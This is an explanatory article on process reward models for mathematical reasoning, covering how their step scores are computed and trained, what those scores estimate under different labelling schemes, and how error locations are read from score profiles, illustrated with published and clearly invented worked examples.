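# Step scores of process reward models as explanations of reasoning errors

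## What is a process reward model, and what does a plot of its step scores show?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model retrained to grade worked solutions. It takes in a problem and a solution, usually in mathematics, and outputs a score after each step that is higher when the solution so far looks sound. Researchers often plot these scores as a line or use them to colour the solution's text from green to red. Readers naturally assume that the reasoning went wrong where the line drops or the text turns red.

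The solution normally comes from another language model. Such models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), one model solved 20.6% of a set of grade-school problems when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when it was trained to output only the answer. The written steps from question to answer are called the chain of thought. The model that writes them is the solver (papers also call it the generator or the policy), and a model that judges the result is a verifier. The term "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, where the verifier's score is the reward that another model is trained to increase.

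An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that learns from solutions with a single label, right or wrong, based on the final answer. A PRM learns from solutions with a label on every step, though what the label means varies from one PRM to another. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) built an ORM and a PRM that differed only in the labels in their training data. Both models output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, so an ORM can produce a step-by-step plot too. Step labels drew interest partly because some solutions reach the right answer through bad steps. In the best earlier system that Uesato and colleagues cite, 14.0% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step.

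A verifier is usually used to choose among several solutions to a problem. In the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a hard mathematics benchmark, and kept the one that their PRM scored highest. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. The conference version by Lightman and colleagues (2024) gives 72.4% for an ORM on the same task and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. To score a whole solution, the team multiplied its step scores together and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct.

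The 78.2% figure measures how many final answers are correct. It would be the same if the PRM gave low scores to correct steps in bad solutions instead of the mistaken ones, so it doesn't show that a low score in a plot marks an error.

### From a solution to a row of scores

What counts as a step is a convention chosen before scoring. Lightman and colleagues trained their solver to put each step on a new line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions at blank lines. A step can therefore be a single sum or a whole paragraph, and either way it gets one score.

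The text then goes into the verifier as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which carries information about that token and the text before it. In an ordinary language model, a final component called the head turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues replaced this head with a small two-layer network that turns the hidden state at the end of a step into a score.

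Published models make the arrangement quite concrete. In the small PRM *Qwen2.5 1.5B SHARP Step*, a special marker token follows every step. The hidden state at that marker is a list of 1,536 numbers, which have come through 28 layers, and the new head reduces them to two outputs, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Call these two outputs z₊ and z₋. The standard way to turn such a pair into a probability is

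score = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the difference z₊ − z₋. Equal outputs give 0.5. A lead of about 3.5 for "correct" gives 0.97.

Other teams get to the same place with different parts. Lightman and colleagues kept the ordinary head and trained the model to predict a label as its next token at the end of each step, so they could use the standard training software unchanged. Their labels came in three kinds (positive, neutral and negative), which meant deciding what to do with the neutral ones when computing a score; they counted them as positive. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the general form as

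rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)),

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps up to and including step t, f is the network with its head, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The survey also covers PRMs that write a critique before they score. The plots discussed here come from the kind that only scores.)

The list in the formula's brackets starts at the problem and stops at step t, so the score does not depend on later steps. This is because the networks behind most PRMs process text from left to right, and the hidden state at any token does not depend on later tokens. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as an equation in which the derivative of a step's score with respect to any later step is zero. A single forward pass, or one run of the whole text through the network, therefore yields every step's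 score, and these scores are in principle the same as those from feeding in the solution one step at a time.

It also means that the verifier computes the score printed beside step 4 from the problem and the first four steps together, not from step 4 alone. Later steps can't change a score, so if a solver makes a slip in step 2 and corrects it in step 3, the score at step 2 stays the same.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues consider this a defect. They point out that in a proof by induction, one may need to see the derivation in steps 3 and 4 before judging the hypothesis in step 2. They therefore run the verifier a second time with the steps in reverse order, so that each step also gets a score based on what follows it, and combine the two scores using a weight that the model learns. Their design is an exception in that a plotted score depends on later text, so anyone reading a plot should know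 which kind of model produced it.

Qwen publishes a real score profile with the code for one of its PRMs. In the problem, a lawn has 18 pink plastic flamingos on Friday. The neighbours paint a third of them white on Saturday and add 18 more pink ones on Sunday. The task is to find how many more pink flamingos than white there are at the end. There should be 12 pink and 6 white after Saturday, and 30 pink and 6 white after Sunday, so the correct answer is 24. The solution goes wrong in its second step, which ends with 18 pink and 6 white, and its final answer is 30. Its four steps score 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0.

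The low score is on the second step, where a human marker would also put it. But that step makes several claims, and some of them are right. It correctly states that there are 12 pink flamingos alongside the 6 white ones, then adds the two numbers and describes the total as pink. The score of 0.19 covers the whole step and does not separate the bad addition from the rest. The final step gives a wrong answer but scores 1.0, so its score can't be measuring whether the answer is right.

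### Where the pictures come from

The coloured solutions go back at least to Cobbe and colleagues, whose verifier was an ORM. They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a solver, and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They then trained the verifier to predict a solution's label after every token. The coloured solutions were a by-product of this choice, which they made to improve performance. Verifiers that predicted at every token learned more slowly at first but ended up better than verifiers that predicted once at the end.

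An appendix to "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" shows five solutions with the text background coloured green for a high score and red for a low one. The paper calls its token-level verifiers "immediately interpretable" because one can look at the values and "better understand how the verifier makes decisions on judging samples". It describes the five solutions as cherry-picked, though they include failures.

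Their own commentary on the five is more cautious than the word "immediately" suggests:

- A correct solution starts with middling scores and gains them gradually. There is no error at the start. Cobbe and colleagues put the early doubt down to training, since a large fraction of the training solutions were wrong.
- Another correct solution gets a low score. They suggest that the verifier may have stumbled over the phrases "4 times" and "4 potatoes" in the problem, and leave it at "potentially".
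- A solution with the right final answer but a faulty explanation gets a low score, which they count as deserved.
- In a wrong solution the scores sink bit by bit, and after a clear mistake (64 dollars spent, where the sum should be 88) they end firmly in the red.
- In the last one the solver subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel, and the verifier rates the solution as correct anyway.

So in a set of five, red can mean a mistake, a habit left over from training, or possibly a confusing phrase in the question, and the colours don't show which. Cobbe and colleagues made sensible guesses at the reasons by reading the text, but didn't test them. They also note that a small verifier works surprisingly well on the output of a much larger solver, and suspect that verifiers may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics". If they are right, a reader who takes a red patch to mean that the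 verifier detected a wrong sum may be overestimating the verifier.

A simpler figure from Lightman and colleagues shows two solutions to the same problem side by side, one right and one wrong, with each step shaded on a scale from green to red. In the wrong solution the mistake is red, and according to the caption, the PRM identified it correctly. This model was trained on individual steps, so there is better reason to read the colours step by step than there was in 2021.

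OpenAI's labellers produced the training data by marking each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The raw collection had 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions before the team removed quality-control items and steps that a labeller could not judge. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because the team did not want to steer them towards one method. To qualify for the job, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

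For most of the collection, the team chose to show labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current version of the PRM. They reasoned that such a solution must contain at least one step the PRM had misjudged. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, but 73.1% of the individual steps are correct, because a typical solution starts well and goes wrong later.

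In the main phase of their work, Lightman and colleagues ended the labelling task at the first negative step, so the labels cover nothing after the first error. They did this to keep the comparison with outcome labels fair and labelling costs low. A PRM trained this way has had almost no examples of what to output after a mistake, so the scores plotted after the first error are extrapolation. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues likewise removed all steps after the first wrong one from the training data of their early models. That may have contributed to the scores of 0.98 and 1.0 that follow the miscounted flamingos, although nobody has shown this for that example.

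Lightman and colleagues say that one advantage of process supervision, their term for training on step labels, is that it is "easier for humans to interpret". People sometimes cite this in support of the plots, but the claim is about how a solver learns to reason. Lightman and colleagues argue that feedback on each step is more precise than one verdict on the whole solution, and that a solver trained on such feedback will tend to reason in ways that people approve of and can follow. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, makes the same argument. Neither tests it, because the experiments measure how often the chosen solution has the right answer, and the team deliberately did not train a solver on the PRM's scores.

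The announcement refers to ten solutions with commentary, but the paper's appendix has twelve: four correct solutions, each ranked first by the PRM among 1,860, four wrong ones in which the PRM detected the mistake, and four wrong ones in which it did not. The appendix describes the four correct solutions as cherry-picked. In one of the solutions with a detected mistake, Lightman and colleagues call the justification in step 8 strange and note that the PRM did not flag it. The PRM flagged a factoring mistake in step 9. One of the undetected mistakes is in a probability problem in which two people exchange coloured balls. The solution counts five ways to end up with identical bags, but there are ten.

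Examples sorted like this show what success and failure look like, but not how common either is, because the team chose to print four of each.

### Pens and a notebook

The following small example and its scores are invented. Someone buys four pens at $3 each and a notebook for $5, and pays with a $20 note. How much change do they get? A solver writes five steps, and a PRM scores each one.

| Step | What the solver wrote | Score |
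|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 12 + 5 = 18 | 0.58 |
| 3 | The change is 20 minus the total | 0.66 |
| 4 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 0.41 |
| 5 | The answer is 2 | 0.08 |

The total should be 17 and the change 3. The first error is in step 2. Step 3 is true. Step 4 subtracts correctly but uses a wrong number, and step 5 repeats the result.

The score profile (the sequence of five scores) is less tidy than the published figures. It falls at step 2, recovers a little, falls again, and reaches its lowest point at the end, three steps after the mistake. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that in existing PRMs, a significant share of the lowest scores in a solution are on the step that gives the answer. The product of the five scores is about 0.012. A rival solution with 0.9 at every step would have a product of 0.59 and be chosen instead, so this imaginary PRM works as a tool for choosing between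 solutions.

Readers can draw at least three different conclusions about an error from the same five scores, and they can easily move from one to the next without noticing.

A reader may conclude that the error is in step 2. This claim is about the text of the solution, so anyone can check it by adding 12 and 5, and its truth doesn't depend on how the verifier reached its score. Lightman and colleagues make the same kind of claim in the caption for their two shaded solutions.

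The reader may instead conclude that the wrong sum caused the verifier's score to drop. This is a claim about cause and effect inside the verifier. The score might have dropped at that step for another reason, such as the line being terse or this PRM tending to score second steps lower than first steps. Cobbe and colleagues had this sort of conclusion in mind when they wrote of understanding how the verifier decides. Whether step scores can support it depends on what we require of an explanation, particularly whether it must be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually caused the output.

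The strongest conclusion is that the solver's computation was on course until step 2 and failed at that sum. This is a claim about the solver, but the scores come from the PRM, which had access only to the five written lines, not to the solver's hidden states. The solver may have added incorrectly at step 2, as it appears. Or it may have arrived at 2 as the answer before writing anything, and then produced a sum that would lead there. The PRM would have given the same five scores if a person had typed the same lines.

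## What is each step score trained to estimate?

The score of 0.58 beside "12 + 5 = 18" looks like a probability, but the plot doesn't show of what. That depends on the labels in the PRM's training data. The general formula for a step score specifies only the network's input and the range of its output, so it fits both a PRM trained on a human marker's verdicts and one trained on how often a solver goes on to get the right answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) mention in a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers use the name "process reward model" for both kinds. The two can give very different scores to the same correct step without either being wrong.

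### Four targets

The target closest to what most readers assume is the correctness of the step itself, given that everything before it is correct:

cₜ = P(step t is correct | steps 1 to t−1 are correct).

Here and below, the verifier also has the problem and the text of steps 1 to t to go on. Gadetsky and colleagues write out the usual way to train for this target, which needs only one label per solution, namely the position of the first error. The step scores imply a probability for each possible position j,

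P(first error at step j) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cⱼ₋₁ × (1 − cⱼ),

and training pushes up the probability of the labelled position. For a solution without errors, training pushes up the product of all the c's.

Human labels train a PRM to estimate roughly whether each step is correct, but a labelling guide can require more than truth. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also moved towards the solution. Everything else was negative. A true but unreasonable step therefore counts against the solution, and a low score from their PRM predicts that a labeller would have objected to the step, not necessarily that the step is false.

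A PRM can instead estimate whether the whole solution so far is free of errors:

Sₜ = P(steps 1 to t are all correct) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₜ.

The right-hand side is the chain rule of probability, which allowed Lightman and colleagues to multiply step scores into a score for a whole solution. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a PRM directly on the complement of this target, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. A mistake in step 2 should keep Sₜ near zero to the end, even if the later steps are sound.

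Success probability concerns a solver as well as a text:

Vₜ = P(solver π, continuing from steps 1 to t, reaches the right final answer).

The values of V for the same five lines differ between a strong solver and a weak one. The standard way to estimate V is Monte Carlo labelling, described below.

Progress is the change in success probability that a step brings about:

Aₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, describe how process advantage verifiers, a 2024 design by Setlur and colleagues, use it. The reward for a step is

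Vₜ(π) + α × (Vₜ(μ) − Vₜ₋₁(μ)),

where π is the current solver, μ is a second solver that serves as a reference, and α sets the weight of progress. So this reward mixes success probability with progress and depends on two solvers.

These targets can differ widely on a hard problem. The appendix of "Let's Verify Step by Step" includes the problem of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the solver gets right 0.1% of the time. If the solver writes a correct first step that barely changes its chance of success, c₁ and S₁ are 1, V₁ is still about 0.001, and A₁ is about 0. On a colour scale from green for high scores to red for low ones, the step would be green under an ideal PRM that estimates c₁ or S₁, and deep red under one that estimates V₁.

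### Monte Carlo labelling

Human step labels are expensive, and a solver's success rate is something a computer can measure. Monte Carlo methods estimate a probability by repeated random sampling. The best-known version for PRMs is Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset by Wang and colleagues (2024), and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues followed it when they began building PRMs at Qwen. It works like this:

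1. Take a problem with a known final answer, and sample a solution from a solver.
2. Cut the solution off after step t, and let a solver finish it several times, independently. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used eight continuations.
3. Compare each continuation's final answer with the known one.
4. Turn the count into a label. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, so it estimates Vₜ. The hard label is positive if any of them succeeds and negative if none does.
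5. Repeat for every step.

Nobody checks the step itself. The Qwen team had about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, so even one step per solution would require at least 24 million continuations.

The example below applies the method to the pens and the notebook, using invented counts. We also assume that the solver succeeds in all eight attempts from the question alone, which gives a baseline for step 1.

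| Step | What the solver wrote | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Progress | Correct, given correct earlier steps? | All correct so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 8 | 1.000 | positive | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 12 + 5 = 18 | 3 | 0.375 | positive | −0.625 | no | no |
| 3 | The change is 20 minus the total | 2 | 0.250 | positive | −0.125 | undefined | no |
| 4 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 0 | 0 | negative | −0.250 | undefined | no |
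| 5 | The answer is 2 | 0 | 0 | negative | 0 | undefined | no |

Three continuations recover from the wrong sum, perhaps because the solver adds the numbers again. That is enough for a positive hard label, so step 2 is labeled correct in the training data and the first negative label falls on step 4, where the subtraction is correct. The soft labels do better because they fall sharply at step 2, and the progress column has its largest drop there. But progress is 0 for both the correct first step and the wrong final answer, because neither changes the solver's chances of reaching the right answer.

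The hard label is wrong here because the solver is good. A weaker solver that never rechecks its sums would have had no successes after step 2, and the label would have been right. If a mistake leaves the solver a 30% chance of recovering, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 94% of the time, and the mistaken step gets a positive label. On hard problems, a correct step can get a negative label. If the solver succeeds only 0.1% of the time after a correct first step, all eight continuations fail about 99% of the time.

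Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried every success threshold for a positive label from 1/8 to 7/8, and their PRMs got worse at both locating errors and choosing between solutions as the threshold rose. Requiring, say, four successes might fix the pens example, since a stricter threshold catches more recoverable mistakes. But it also labels more correct steps on hard problems as wrong, which may explain why the PRMs got worse.

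Soft labels avoid the threshold but have other problems. With eight samples, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18 if the true success probability is 0.5. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also argue that a correct step should have a label of 1, and that training a PRM to output 0.6 for many correct steps makes it harder to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. They found little difference between soft and hard labels on 3 million Monte Carlo samples, but hard labels did much better after they filtered the data down to 1.5 million cleaner samples.

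Lee and colleagues do without continuations. They ask a language model how probable it finds the right answer with and without the step, and do the same for a handful of wrong answers (four by default). The label for step i is

[log p(A | q, sᵢ) − log p(A | q)] − average over wrong answers Ã of [log p(Ã | q, sᵢ) − log p(Ã | q)],

where q is the question and A the right answer. This is a relative of progress. It is positive when the step shifts the model towards the right answer and away from the wrong ones. The team reports that labelling took 84% less time than Monte Carlo labelling and generated 98% fewer tokens.

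In the pens example, "12 + 5 = 18" should get a negative label because it makes an answer of 2 more likely, but "The answer is 2" would probably get a lower one. To train a PRM on these labels, Lee and colleagues subtract the median, divide by a measure of spread, and map the result to the range from 0 to 1. A label of 0.5 then marks a step that is typical of the dataset, so a score of 0.5 from such a PRM does not mean that the step has a 50% chance of being wrong.

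### Comparing the labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested how the choice of labels affects a PRM. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. Two sets covered the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from a judge model, a larger language model prompted to check each step. The other two were the published Math-Shepherd labels and the human labels of PRM800K. They measured how well each PRM found the first error on the ProcessBench benchmark, and how often it picked, from eight solutions, one with the right answer.

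| Labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (average F1) | Picking from eight (average accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

F1 here combines the accuracy on solutions that contain an error with the accuracy on solutions that don't. Training on human labels gave much better results at finding errors, even though that dataset was the smallest. The right-hand column provides little information, since its four figures lie within two points of each other and simply taking the most common answer gets 66.2%.

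The cleanest comparison is between the judge model's labels and the new Monte Carlo labels, because both cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, which OpenAI had selected for being convincing, so some of the human labels' advantage may come from the solutions.

The results by difficulty are consistent with the idea that Monte Carlo labels can mark a correct step as wrong because the problem is hard. The PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo labels was the best of the four on grade-school problems, but it correctly found no error in only 41.3% of the correct solutions to olympiad problems, against 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which are also Monte Carlo labels, was too lenient instead. It passed 93.8% of the correct olympiad solutions but found the error in only 7.4% of the faulty ones. Monte Carlo labels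 can therefore make a PRM too harsh or too lenient, and difficulty alone can't explain both.

The team's remedy was a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge model agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed. A PRM trained on those samples found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all of the Monte Carlo labels.

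The two methods disagreed on 60% of the samples, a large share. Some of this must be noise, because eight continuations are few and judge models make mistakes. But the methods would disagree even if both labelled without error. In the pens example, a perfect judge picks step 2 and the hard labels pick step 4, so the filter discards the solution. The only faulty solutions it keeps are those in which the solver never recovered from the first error. It should also discard most solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step, because the judge marks the step as wrong but the continuations succeed. Losing these solutions seems to have done limited harm, since the PRMs that Qwen trained on filtered data and released were better on average at catching errors in such solutions than the other open PRMs in the team's comparison.

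The same experiments provide a check that the scores mean different things. Multiplying the scores along a solution makes sense if they estimate cₜ, but not if they estimate Vₜ, because each V already accounts for the steps still to come. Suppose V rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.0 over a correct solution to a hard problem. The product is only 0.12, while the last value correctly indicates certainty. Consistent with this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score was the best guide to the whole solution for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum was better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

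Success probability is still useful for deciding which of several partial solutions a solver should continue, since the best choice is the one most likely to reach a correct answer. It becomes misleading when a reader assumes that a low V means the step is a mistake.

### After the first error

The table for the pens has "undefined" under steps 3 to 5 because cₜ assumes that the earlier steps are correct, and they aren't. Step 4, 20 − 18 = 2, can reasonably be called correct or incorrect. A teacher who gives marks for method would accept it, since the subtraction is right and the solver used the total it had, but a teacher who asks whether the change really is $2 would not. Jia and colleagues conclude that the correctness of individual steps after an error is ill-defined, and label the solution so far instead. Gadetsky and colleagues say more cautiously that the meaning of correctness may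 become ambiguous after an error.

Jia and colleagues cite Lightman and colleagues for this point, but Lightman and colleagues stop at the first error for practical reasons, to keep the comparison between step labels and a single right-or-wrong label fair and to limit labelling work. When labelling stops there, both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. Without an answer key, a labeller has to find the first mistake anyway to judge the solution, so marking it takes no extra work.

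Because the steps after a mistake have no labels, one PRM could score them high and another could score them low, and both would fit the training data equally well.

### Scores that fall and stay down

One response is to build the behaviour after an error into the model. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, do this with a method they call Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). Their PRM outputs a number h(t) at each step, the probability that the solution enters a "wrong state" at step t, given that it was not in one before. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer yield the right answer. The probability of having avoided it so far is

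S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

This has the form of the whole-prefix formula above, with "correct" replaced by "not yet lost". Training uses three penalties. For a solution with the right answer, the penalty is −log S(T), where T is the last step, so the model learns to keep S high throughout. For one with a wrong answer, a penalty of −log(1 − S(T)) pushes the final value down, and another pushes up the probability that the wrong state began exactly at the labelled step z:

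−log[h(z) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(z−1))].

The team trained a solver on these scores, rewarding each step with log(1 − h(t)). These rewards sum to log S(T), which links each step's reward to the outcome.

Suppose CRM gives the five steps of the pens solution h-values of 0.01, 0.20, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.05. Then 1 − h(t) is 0.99, 0.80, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.95, while S(t), the running product of those values, is 0.99, 0.79, 0.71, 0.07 and 0.07. S(t) can't rise, because it is a product of numbers none of which exceeds 1. It therefore can't show a misleading recovery after an error, as 1 − h(t) does at step 5. But if uncertainty about step 2 lowers S(t), it also can't rise again when step 3 confirms that step 2 was correct.

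The invented drop is at step 4 because Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained CRM on Math-Shepherd, which uses hard Monte Carlo step labels. Under such labels, the pens solution enters its wrong state at step 4. The labels match CRM's definition well, since a step from which no continuation succeeds is a fair approximation to a lost position, though it isn't the first mistake. The paper also describes S(t) as the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but by its own formulas this is true only at the last step. Before that, S(t) accounts for the steps so far but not for errors that may come later.

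An appendix plots CRM's scores for two solutions beside those of an ORM and PQM, a 2025 method by Li and Li that learns how the steps of a solution should rank against one another. Adding the same amount to all of PQM's scores for a solution would not affect training, because only the ranking matters, so the same score may not mean the same thing in two solutions. According to Zhang, Shan and colleagues, the plots show that the ORM's scores fluctuate with little relation to the errors, PQM sometimes gives high scores after a fatal error, and CRM's scores stay high until the error, then drop and remain low.

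The contrast is clear, but two solutions chosen by the method's inventors are weak evidence. If the plotted quantity is S(t), the formula guarantees the flat stretch after the drop, so only the position of the drop is informative. The solutions come from Math-Shepherd's validation set. If the marked errors are that dataset's own labels, the plots show that CRM can reproduce Monte Carlo labels on new solutions, but not whether a human marker would put the errors in the same places.

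### Learning from final answers alone

CRM's third penalty requires the position z. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed that penalty, leaving only right-or-wrong labels on whole solutions, the accuracy of CRM's picks from 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% for taking the most common answer.

Jia and colleagues try to train step scores using only labels for the final answer. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means deciding which steps are responsible for a wrong answer. Some methods spread responsibility evenly across the steps, and Monte Carlo labelling bases it on what happens later. Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a solution is only as strong as its weakest step. They define pₜ as the probability that the solution contains an error by step t, and treat the whole solution as wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes is. Statisticians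 call this multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups and a group is positive if any member is.

The obvious way to train is to take the largest pₜ as the prediction for the whole solution. When they tried this, the PRM quickly turned into an ORM. It gave meaningful output only at the last step and a trivial value everywhere before. This makes sense, because the complete solution contains all the information needed to predict its label, and nothing in the training forces the model to commit itself earlier. They therefore use a weighted average,

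P(solution is wrong) = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α),

so that suspicious steps count for more but every step counts for something. With invented values of 0.05, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for the pens, and α = 1, the result is 0.80, between the plain average of 0.71 and the maximum of 0.95. A smaller α moves it towards the maximum. A larger one spreads the blame more evenly, which in their tests helped on olympiad problems and hurt on grade-school ones, where the PRM is more likely to blame correct early steps for a later failure.

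With the same solutions and base model, this PRM was better at finding first errors than one trained on Monte Carlo labels (an average F1 of 40.2 against 27.8), though Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it still lags behind PRMs trained on human step labels. When they trained a PRM on human-labelled solutions but kept only whether each solution contained a wrong step, it came close to one trained on all the step labels. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from using the final answer to judge whether any step is wrong, which fails whenever a solver gets the right answer by faulty reasoning.

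### When a later step repairs the error

A solver may also correct its mistake. Suppose step 3 of the pens solution had been "Wait, 12 + 5 is 17", and the solution had ended with the correct $3. Such phrases are common in machine reasoning. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a solver on CRM's scores, words such as "wait" and "recheck" became more frequent as accuracy rose, although a "wait" does not prove that the solver then fixed anything.

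The definitions now differ on whether there was an error at all. A labeller who follows the rules of Lightman and colleagues marks step 2 negative and stops before reaching the repair. Under the whole-prefix definition of Jia and colleagues, every prefix from step 2 onward counts as wrong because it still contains the error. Their training label, however, comes from the final answer, so it marks the same solution as free of errors. Their main analysis excludes self-correction, but they say the method can be extended to it.

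Success probability dips at step 2 and returns to nearly 1 at step 3. Progress is negative at step 2 and positive by about the same amount at step 3. Hard Monte Carlo labels are positive at every step. Under CRM, the solution was never in a wrong state because it reached the right answer, so training pushes up the score at step 2.

If the scores estimate success probability, we would therefore expect them to dip and recover when an error is made and then repaired. But this pattern doesn't prove that an error was repaired. The scores for the flamingo problem were 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0, even though nothing in that solution was repaired.

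## How is an error location read off the scores?

A reader needs a rule to turn a row of scores into a step number. People looking at a plot usually apply one without thinking, but researchers have to write theirs into code. In the invented example about the pens and the notebook, the scores were 0.97, 0.58, 0.66, 0.41 and 0.08, and the mistake was in step 2. Three common rules each pick a different step from these scores.

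| Rule | Step picked | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First score below 0.5 | 4 | 0.41 is the first score under the cutoff |
| Largest drop | 2 | The score falls by 0.39, against 0.25 at step 4 and 0.33 at step 5 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 0.08 is the minimum |

All three rules pick step 2 in the flamingo solution, where the steps score 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0, so this example gives no basis for choosing between them.

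Researchers usually use the cutoff. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) give each step the label to which the verifier assigns the higher probability, which with two labels amounts to a cutoff of 0.5. But 0.5 is special only if the scores are accurate probabilities. In the pens example, any cutoff between 0.58 and 0.97 picks step 2, and any between 0.08 and 0.41 picks step 5.

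The other two rules, lowest score and largest drop, always pick a step, even in a perfect solution, so a reader who uses either one needs a separate way to decide whether there is an error. The largest-drop rule also can't pick step 1 unless it has a starting value to compare that step's score with.

How much it matters to pick the wrong step depends on how the pick is used. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm cuts a doubtful solution at a chosen step, keeps the steps before it and samples a new continuation. It cuts at the earliest step whose score minus an allowance for uncertainty is below a threshold. The paper's simpler version cuts at the lowest-scoring step. In the pens example, that would be step 5, so the wrong sum would remain in the part that is kept, whereas cutting too early would only waste some computation.

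### From scores to first-error probabilities

A more principled method may exist if the PRM's training target is known. Suppose each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that all earlier steps are. The formula for training such PRMs then also gives the probability that the first error occurs at a given step. Gadetsky and colleagues let the position of the first error run from 1 to T + 1, where T is the number of steps and T + 1 means that there is no error, so the probabilities sum to 1.

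If each score is instead the probability that the whole solution so far is correct, the probability that the first error occurs at step t is the previous step's score minus the score at step t. For the first step, the previous score is 1.

| First error at | Scores for single steps | Scores for the whole solution so far |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Step 2 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Step 3 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
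| Step 4 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Step 5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| No error | 0.01 | 0.08 |

In the middle column, step 2 is the most probable position, at 0.97 × 0.42 = 0.41. Step 5 has by far the lowest score but gets only 0.14, because there is only a 15% chance that the first four steps are all correct. The formula therefore discounts low scores that come late, unlike the cutoff and the minimum.

The scores can also be used to estimate by what point an error has probably occurred. Their running product is 0.97 after step 1, 0.56 after step 2 and 0.37 after step 3, so by step 3 an error has more likely than not occurred. Every step except the first has now been a candidate for the error location under some reasonable rule.

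The right-hand column justifies the largest-drop rule, because the step with the largest drop is now by definition the most probable error location. It also contains a negative probability, because the pens scores rise at step 3. Under the whole-solution definition that Jia and colleagues use, scores should never rise, since an error stays in the solution.

The score could rise because step 3 gave the verifier new evidence that step 2 was fine. Subtracting one score from the other assumes that both rest on the same information, so in that case the difference isn't a probability. The middle column depends on a milder version of this assumption, that later steps don't change the verdict on earlier ones. The running product of Zhang, Shan and colleagues rules out such rises. They add that its values mean the same thing in every solution, which is necessary to apply a single cutoff to many solutions.

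Neither formula holds if the scores estimate the solver's probability of success. A drop then measures how much a step reduced that probability, which depends on how high it was before the step. On a problem that the solver gets right 5% of the time, even a fatal mistake can lower the score by at most 0.05. A correct but awkward step on an easier problem could lower it by more. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag the first step of the hard problem even if that step was correct.

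### Testing the largest drop

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested the largest-drop rule in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their verifier learns without step labels, from expert solutions and a solver's own attempts. An attempt counts as good if its answer matches the expert's and as bad otherwise. Expert solutions that the team deliberately corrupted also count as bad. The verifier gives a score at every token or every fifteenth token.

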